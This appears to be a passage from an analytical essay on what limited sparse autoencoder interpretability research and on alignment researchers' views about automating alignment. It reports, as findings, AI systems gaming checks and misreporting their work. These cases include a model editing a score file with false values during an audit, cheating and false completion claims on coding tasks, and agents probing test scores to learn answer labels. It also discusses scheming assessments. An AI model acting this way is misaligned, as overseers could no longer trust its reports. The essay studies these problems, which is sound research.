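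On the unfamiliar data, the probe scored above 0.999, where 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one. A single dictionary feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also did well on similar requests, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

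They also tried to fix the dictionaries, which had been trained on ordinary text. They trained new ones on chat data and, separately, gave the old ones extra training on it. Both approaches helped, but the extra training closed only about half the gap to the probe. Resetting some of the features first made no clear difference, and neither did adding examples from the task itself. More work of this kind had thus stopped helping on this task, although the researchers warn that their measurements may have been too noisy to detect small gains.

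*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached similar conclusions on a wide range of datasets. Dictionary features sometimes beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. Earlier studies that reported successes had each examined a single example in detail, and their comparisons with other methods varied in rigour.

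The field still had a backlog of open problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions, described what remained to be solved. But an open problem isn't an idea in the sense used here, because it doesn't specify what to test. Smith and colleagues came close to documenting a shortage of ideas. They were putting fundamental work on sparse autoencoders aside for the time being, but could imagine returning if they found an important and tractable direction, or if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

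They also identified a second shortage, which was research into the method's limits and how to measure them. They wrote that future work should spend more time on this and less on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

### 2025: transcoders and circuit tracing

In the same month, Anthropic published work that extended the agenda with a method it called circuit tracing. A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activity at one point, but not how the layer changes it. A transcoder predicts the output of part of a layer from its input, again through a long list of mostly inactive features. Researchers can then trace how features in early layers contribute to features in later ones, and eventually to the model's answer. Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the model activated features for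 Texas before answering "Austin".

The researchers said that their diagrams gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the method didn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. These limits are documented, but it is harder to judge whether extra staff or compute sped up the work. The work needed dictionaries with millions of features, so it probably couldn't have happened without the scaling of 2024, though this is an inference.

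Smith and colleagues were also pessimistic about transcoders and thought that none of these techniques was likely to make a major difference soon. Two leading groups with good access to people, compute and each other's papers thus drew opposite conclusions about where to put their effort. This makes it doubtful that a single constraint limited the whole agenda at that point.

### Where the agenda stands in 2026

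Research on sparse autoencoders has continued, but so have doubts about them. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes them as a scalable way to obtain interpretable features, and *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tries to explain features from a model's weights. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial data from known features and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This is a bad sign because the correct answers were known, although the artificial data may differ from a language model's activity in ways that matter.

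One of the year's most prominent interpretability results uses a different method, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they measure how a small change in its activity would affect the final layer, then average this over many positions in a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix converts the layer's activity into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary. High-scoring words are those the model is disposed to output, now or later.

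The lens worked well for some purposes. When the researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said it had been thinking of rugby. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that during the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to. The lens showed the word "manipulation" as the model typed the false values.

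The lens probably shouldn't count as part of the sparse autoencoder agenda. Gurnee and colleagues present it as a refinement of the logit lens, an older technique that applies the model's final word-scoring step to earlier layers. It doesn't require training a dictionary, because each direction corresponds to a word already in the model's vocabulary. The work does share the superposition hypothesis with the sparse autoencoder agenda, and it also breaks activity down into a small number of directions, typically no more than 25 at once. But these directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, so the lens can't provide the complete list of features that people hoped for in 2023. This limits the comparison with alternating current, since the lens replaces only part of what sparse autoencoders were meant to do.

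A shortage of effort is therefore the least supported answer for what limited the agenda in 2026. The record has no evidence that larger dictionaries would fix the 9% result, though no one seems to have documented that they wouldn't.

### Alternation and its rivals

The next table sets out the case for alternation, with the limit that best fits the theory in each phase.

| Phase | Suggested limit | Basis |
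|---|---|---|
| Toy models, 2022 | ideas, for lack of a method that worked on real models | inferred, and the documented backlog points to effort |
| First dictionaries, 2023 | effort | inferred |
| Scaling, 2024 | effort and compute | documented for the size of dictionaries |
| Defects and negative results, 2024–25 | ideas | documented, along with a shortage of good measures |
| Circuit tracing, 2025 | ideas | documented gap in the method, inferred limit |
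| 2026 | unclear | inferred |

On this reading, the limit moved from ideas to effort and then back to ideas, which is what we would expect if the follow-up rate started high after a new method and then fell.

But alternation is easy to find in a short history. The sequence in the table changes twice, and labelling the first five phases "ideas" or "effort" by coin toss would produce at least two changes 69% of the time.

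A rival explanation is that a single conceptual gap limited the agenda throughout, because nobody knew what a model's true features were or whether it had any. Elhage and colleagues avoided the question by choosing the features themselves. Three years later, Smith and colleagues said it was unclear whether true concepts exist inside a model. If they don't, no amount of compute would have found them, and scaling in 2024 produced larger dictionaries without bringing the goal closer.

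The evidence for this gap is mixed. Smith and colleagues listed several possible reasons for their negative result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have failed. The dictionary may also have missed relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. They guessed that several of these reasons were true, and said it was extremely hard to tell a fundamental problem from a fixable one. They also praised Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, a fairly small change to the training objective that made substantial progress on feature absorption. If such a small change can do so much to reduce a major defect, at least some of the trouble wasn't conceptual.

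The conceptual gap is also compatible with alternating limits. It could have been the ultimate bottleneck throughout, while compute limited the next result in 2024. Only the claim that effort achieved nothing at all rules out alternation.

The other rival explanation is that the agenda lacked a good measure of success. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post on the research by Kantamneni and colleagues, says that most studies had relied on indirect measures such as reconstruction error. It argues that we can't be sure there is any progress without improvement on a task useful in the real world.

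Smith and colleagues give an example of how badly an indirect measure can mislead. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features. Of these, 9,900 respond to particular pairs of words and are perfectly interpretable, while the other 100 are uninterpretable but do almost all of the reconstruction. The average interpretability score is 0.99 out of 1. But if the 100 uninterpretable features account for 90% of all activations, the average weighted by how often each feature is active is only 0.10. Researchers who used the simple average could spend a year improving this dictionary and learn very little.

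This explanation is best documented for 2023 to 2025. Comparing linear probes with dictionary features took little compute and no conceptual breakthrough, so people could have done it as soon as the first dictionaries appeared. The comparison seems to have come late mainly because researchers were busy making dictionaries larger, although that is inferred. Automated research has already had the same problem, with agents that improved a score without improving the models.

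A better measure doesn't remove the difficulty, though. After their experiment, Smith and colleagues were less sure that even an ideal dictionary should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. They thought a single success or failure might come down to luck in the choice of task. The comparisons with probes also didn't lead to rapid progress on sparse autoencoders. At Google DeepMind, they mainly led people to move to other work, such as comparing models with each other and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. If that work goes well, other agendas will have benefited from measuring properly.

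How much the agenda's main limit alternated between ideas and effort depends on what counts as output. If output is the number of features in a dictionary, effort and compute clearly limited the agenda in 2024. If output is success on practical tasks, the evidence that they did is much weaker, and people kept scaling because they had no measure of how useful the dictionaries were. Practical success is closer to the agenda's purpose, so the missing measure probably explains those years better. It explains less about 2022, when the agenda had no dictionaries to measure.

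### What one case can show

Rosenberg warned that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing", even though his came from many industries. This section covers only one agenda, which is attractive as an example partly because its phases are clear. An agenda that ran out of ideas after two papers would leave little to analyse. Published papers also cover the ideas people tested better than the ones they dropped, so any phase may have had a backlog of ideas that left no trace.

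Hindsight affects the coding as well. When researchers chose to scale in 2024, they didn't have the negative results that now make it easy to call that scaling a detour. The number of alternations also depends on how 2022 is labelled. Calling it a shortage of effort, as its documented backlog suggests, would leave one change instead of two. A fairer test would give several people the same statements with dates and outcomes removed, ask them which input was short, and check whether they agree. Better still, researchers could record now what they think limits an agenda and what they expect to happen if it gets more of that input.

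The growth of dictionaries in 2024 is hard to reconcile with the view that more effort and compute never speed up interpretability research. The repairs tried in 2025 failed, which makes it hard to argue that more effort and compute always help. We can't infer from this one case how often agendas go through such changes, or what would have happened if the people who built larger dictionaries had spent 2024 testing the small ones.

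## What alignment researchers say is scarce, and whether they disagree

Alignment researchers have published views on what limits their work. Some views concern the whole field, while others concern only the plan to have AI do the research. The researchers also use "bottleneck" in several senses.

### Directions, questions and the people to pursue them

Wen and colleagues think alignment is limited today by a shortage of human researchers, because the field has more exciting directions than people to pursue them. Agents that took over well-specified problems would free researchers for vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement more. The field is small. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* puts the number of full-time researchers thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI at about 100 when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and at roughly six times that by 2025.

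This is close to the strict claim Priya made about the agenda with 10 ideas, where one more idea would only add to the backlog. But a direction isn't much use until someone turns it into a question that an experiment or a proof could answer. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, David Africa (2026) thinks most of his team's agendas are stuck at this step, and says that three of the five lack the right questions. For example, testing for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, requires a definition precise enough to show that the test measures the right thing.

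In March 2026, Africa expected AI to take over well-specified work almost completely within 6 to 12 months. He expected much less help with formalising problems, perhaps a twofold improvement, and no sudden change within 18 months. He therefore advised funders to stop funding people who mainly implement other people's ideas, and to look for people with good judgement about what to study. This is a ranking claim, because it concerns how funders should spend the next dollar. He admitted that hardly any quantitative evidence exists on how well AI can formalise problems.

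Africa may be describing the same shortage as Wen and colleagues. Suppose a field has 100 directions, ten people who each take three months to turn a direction into a testable question, and AI agents that can each test a question in a week. The field produces 40 testable questions a year, few enough for one agent to test. Another direction or another agent would add nothing, but another person who can formalise problems would add four questions a year. Africa could describe this as a shortage of questions, and Wen and colleagues could describe it as a shortage of researchers.

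Africa also reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, thinks people who are good at carrying out research are a key labour bottleneck, and that he thinks a lack of taste is the primary bottleneck. These are second-hand summaries, but the two views are consistent if Greenblatt was ranking several shortages.

### Ideas that feel scarce and problems that look easy

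*The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* describes how individuals cling to their first big idea, a habit that could also waste a lot of a field's effort. If five people each spend six extra months on a failed idea, they use up 30 researcher-months, which is all that the agenda with 10 ideas had. The essay recommends looking for other ideas, which people can do without giving up the first one, and they judge the first one more fairly once they have an alternative.

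If this is right, ideas aren't the bottleneck in the sense of an input that can't be bought, since people can get more of them by looking. But the essay's author also learned to judge ideas by seeing them fail, and lost a couple of thousand dollars on one. An alignment researcher whose idea concerns AI systems that don't exist yet may not get to see it fail, and could collect many ideas without getting better at choosing between them.

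*The Field of AI Alignment* makes a harsher claim, that most people in the field work where progress is easy. In the essay's example, Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it knows when nobody can check its answers. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets modest but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying.

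This can happen whatever anyone's motives are. Suppose 50 newcomers choose hard problems and 50 choose easy ones, and after a year 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have enough results to continue. The field then has 5 people on hard problems and 40 on easy ones. As the essay concedes, the same would happen if the easy problems were the most valuable, so this mix doesn't show that the field has gone wrong. The essay assumes that it has and links to arguments for that claim elsewhere.

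On this view, the scarce input is people who can make progress on the hard problems. The essay puts the necessary skill at about the level of a physics postdoc and says nothing replaces years of technical study. This is an ultimate claim, because easy work could keep producing papers without bringing anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence. It is also partly an unbuyable claim, because funders can't train such people quickly.

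The best reply is that work on easier problems might make the hard ones easier. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues that it makes sense to build AI systems that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, then use them to work out how to align more capable systems. He thinks building these systems is probably much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. *The Field of AI Alignment* lists a similar argument among the rationalisations for avoiding hard problems. Some people may well use it that way, but that doesn't affect whether the plan would work.

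### Work that has to be done in order

Another view is that alignment is short of serial time, the time needed for steps that can't start until earlier ones are finished. Many people can study a model's behaviour at once, but a new concept may take someone years to develop, and others may have to learn it before they can find its flaws. If so, speeding up AI development to attract more people to alignment would be a mistake, because they would arrive with less time left.

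Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, shows how much this can matter. If a share s of the work has to be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly among N times as many workers, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

| Share done in sequence | 10 times the workers | 100 times | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

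Suppose a research programme would take its present staff ten years, three of them for steps that have to be done in order. With 100 times the staff, it would take three years and about four weeks, which is soon enough if the results are needed in three and a half years. Now suppose that increasing the staff another tenfold would also bring the deadline forward by a year. The extra workers would save about three weeks, and the programme would miss the new deadline.

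Amdahl's law overstates how much extra staff speed up the parallel part, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If 100 times the staff do the parallel part only 10 times as fast, the overall speed-up with a 30% serial share is 2.7.

Serial time is partly an input and partly a property of the task. The task determines the length of the chain of steps, just as it determined the six months needed for each test in the agenda with 10 ideas, though a new idea might shorten the chain by letting people skip a step or do two at once. The time left before the results are needed is an input, because a programme can run out of it and would gain from having more. A team can't give itself more of this time, but companies or governments could by slowing AI development. Calendar time helps only if people build on one another's results. If everyone starts afresh, ten years of research may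 get the field no further than the first step.

An AI system might also get through the chain faster than a person. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* roughly calculates what a company could achieve if it stopped advancing capabilities and used its computers for alignment. Every month, 15,000 AI researchers would each do 15 months of work, because they would work five times as fast as a person and 24 hours a day instead of eight. (The post's assumptions seem to imply about 40,000 researchers, but their speed would be the same.) At that speed, a three-year chain would take less than two and a half months. The post says its estimate of how much computation replaces a second of a researcher's work is more or less made up, so these figures only illustrate the argument.

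Some steps, such as training runs, won't speed up that much, and the same post warns that human supervisors could delay the work because they are slow or too few. Suppose one of the three serial years is spent waiting for training runs and human review, which AI researchers can't shorten. With 100 AI researchers for each current staff member, each working 15 times as fast, the ten-year programme still takes nearly 14 months.

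The claim that serial time is scarce is about what ultimately limits progress, and no single team can buy more of that time. The strength of the claim depends on how much of the chain of research steps only people or slow experiments can complete. Publication history is a poor guide to this, because steps published in one order may not have had to be done in that order. In sparse autoencoder research, the toy models, first dictionaries, larger dictionaries and circuit tracing look like four steps in a chain that took about three years. But researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on images in 2011, so some of the work could have started much earlier.

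### Work that is hard to judge

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the main difficulty in automating alignment research will be telling whether the results are right. They are concerned with "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Deciding whether a picture contains a bus is also a fuzzy task, but it isn't hard to supervise because people do it well.

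The most important of these tasks is an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the next AI system is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't put a dangerous system to work to see what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, and decide how much they can infer from each result about the system's real aims. They then have to combine these results, which may all be wrong for the same reason.

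For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, and ten papers each report a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that an assumption behind all ten papers is wrong, in which case any model would pass. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. More effort on tests that share the assumption, even a thousand more papers, would hardly lower it, but one test that doesn't rely on the assumption could help a lot. These figures are also invented, but Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case.

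Human researchers make mistakes like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI agents. Training agents to produce work people approve of tends to leave the mistakes people don't notice. Agents also make errors that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as using a file name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. And they can produce research faster than anyone can review it. Current models already misreport their work. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily for now, but Seth Herd, an alignment researcher quoted by Transformer, expects it to get harder to tell when a more intelligent model is fooling itself, and therefore us.

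In most sciences, later work corrects such mistakes. Physicists eventually gave up the aether, the medium they had thought carried light, after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers that the assessment was wrong. Their claim is about the final outcome, so more research could keep giving useful results and still end in a confident mistake.

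Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks much of alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. His main worry is what he calls conceptual research, where people can argue about a claim but can't check it with an experiment or a proof before they have to rely on it. He would automate the testable work first and use it to find better ways of judging the rest. He also points out that the first automated researchers need only match top human experts, so their work should be much easier to check than a superintelligence's.

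This reply works well for individual experiments but less well for the overall assessment, which Carlsmith agrees is partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that people could make that assessment for the first automated researchers without much new conceptual work from AI. Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that people can combine the evidence correctly, even when each piece is sound.

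### Institutions and other practical limits

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, claims that institutions matter most for alignment research. It opposes the view that AI's lack of capability limits the research, which would therefore speed up as the systems become more dangerous. Some forecasters have inferred from that view that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

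An institution's capacity to review results could limit research. Suppose a laboratory has a committee that decides which safety results to use, and it can consider 5 a month. The laboratory can then use at most 60 a year, whether its agents produce 100 or 1,000. Better agents could still help by submitting more valuable results or doing part of the committee's work. But if they summarise the evidence, the committee has to trust their summaries, which brings back the problem that AI research is difficult to judge.

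More alignment research wouldn't directly fix some institutional problems. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* points out that a company might need to pause at the right moment, which could require commitments made well in advance, and that well-meaning people could easily get this wrong. The post also warns that the company could lose its lead immediately if someone stole its models.

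Carlsmith lists several practical ways automated alignment research could fail even if the AI systems aren't scheming. The field is young, so there may be too few examples of good research to train on and too few experts to give feedback. Companies may not do the tedious work of adapting their systems to the task, or may not provide enough computing power, money or staff. They may also run out of time. He calls these problems extremely serious and says he has no clever solutions.

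Any of them could stop the plan from working, much as any component could ruin the product in Kremer's O-ring model, and he doesn't choose one as the bottleneck. Money could probably pay for the tedious work and more computing power, but it can't quickly supply experts or examples that don't exist.

### Claims that are compatible

| Source of the claim | What is scarce | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
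| Wen and colleagues | researchers, at present | strict |
| Africa | well-formalised questions and strategic judgement | ranking |
| *The Feeling of Idea Scarcity* | ideas only seem scarce | denies the unbuyable reading |
| *The Field of AI Alignment* | people who can make headway on hard problems | ultimate, partly unbuyable |
| Argument from serial time | time for steps that have to be done in order | ultimate and unbuyable |
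| Bowkis and colleagues | reliable judgement of research | ultimate |
| *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* | institutional capacity | ranking |
| Carlsmith | several things, any of which could be decisive | ultimate |

Someone could accept nearly all of these claims. Wen and colleagues may be right that one more researcher would produce more results today, and *The Field of AI Alignment* may be right that those results won't solve the hard problems. Priya and Tom disagreed in the same way about the agenda with 10 ideas. Promising ideas may also be fairly easy to find in general but rare on the problems that matter most.

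Wen et al. and Bowkis et al. disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both expect evaluation to become more important as agents do more of the research. But the measures Wen et al. want for scoring agents' methods wouldn't show how to combine the results into a safety assessment.

The two ranking claims are harder to reconcile. Africa would spend the next dollar on people with good judgement, while the position paper suggests spending it on institutions. At most one ranking is right unless they apply to different organisations, or partly agree because the institutions in question are ways of finding and using good judgement.

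### Disagreements that evidence could settle

Researchers disagree most clearly about whether many low-effort attempts can replace insight. Wen and colleagues think it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. Anthropic makes a similar suggestion about the volume of ideas. Africa doubts that AI can replace human judgement about which formal version of a problem captures the real concern. They disagree less about problems whose solutions can be scored, since Africa also reports the view that brute force can partly replace intuition in machine learning.

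The studies of automated researchers haven't settled this, because they used problems whose solutions could be scored and didn't test the people whom Africa and *The Field of AI Alignment* consider scarce. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* acknowledges that its 28 human participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, although each had published on the relevant kind of failure. Researchers at leading laboratories might have had more time and resources to develop better ideas.

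A better test would use a conceptual problem that someone has solved but not published. Agents would make 10, 100 or 1,000 attempts without a score, then choose the one they think is best. Experts who know the solution would grade both the chosen attempt and the best of all the attempts.

| As the number of attempts grows | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Both the best attempt and the chosen one improve | volume can replace insight on this problem |
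| The best attempt improves but the chosen one doesn't | agents can find good ideas but can't recognise them |
| Neither improves | more attempts can't make up for missing insight |

The second result would count partly against both sides, because the agents would have found a good answer by producing many, but someone with good judgement would still have to pick it out.

The dispute between Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues depends on how well people can judge AI research. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have spent proposing them. That is encouraging, but quick checks can miss things. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat. In one case, agents worked out the correct label for a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers caught these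 cheats, but they cannot know how many others they missed.

Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while a team of reviewers tries to find them with AI help. This could be done for many collections, some with no planted errors, and the reviewers could also estimate how likely each collection's overall conclusion is to be true. If the reviewers caught nearly all the errors and their estimates were well calibrated, that would support Carlsmith's optimism. If they found most individual errors but were overconfident about the overall conclusions, that would be strong evidence for the problem Bowkis and colleagues describe. The test would still be easier than the real task if agents trained to please reviewers make subtler mistakes than agents told to hide errors.

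Carlsmith and *The Field of AI Alignment* also disagree about whether work on testable problems will help with the hard ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying part of this with questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Researchers could develop AI assistance on experimental questions and see whether it also helps non-experts judge conceptual ones. If it helped only with experimental questions, Carlsmith's plan would look much less promising. Success would be weaker evidence for his plan than failure would be against it, because some alignment problems may be too hard for experts too.

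To compare the effects of institutions and AI capability, a laboratory could run a two-by-two experiment that varies the model and the process for reviewing and using results. If a more capable model alone led to many more findings that other teams could replicate and that the laboratory used, structural barriers would probably not be the main limit there. If the model helped only when combined with a better process, the laboratory would need both.

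Disagreement over serial time will probably take longer to resolve. A useful test is to measure the time between one conceptual advance and the next that depends on it. The serial argument will look stronger if research groups with ten times as many agents run experiments much faster but these gaps hardly shrink, and weaker if agents regularly make the next advance within weeks. Africa's forecast can be checked sooner. If AI can reliably turn vague alignment concerns into questions that experts accept by September 2027, he was wrong about how soon formalisation would stop being scarce.
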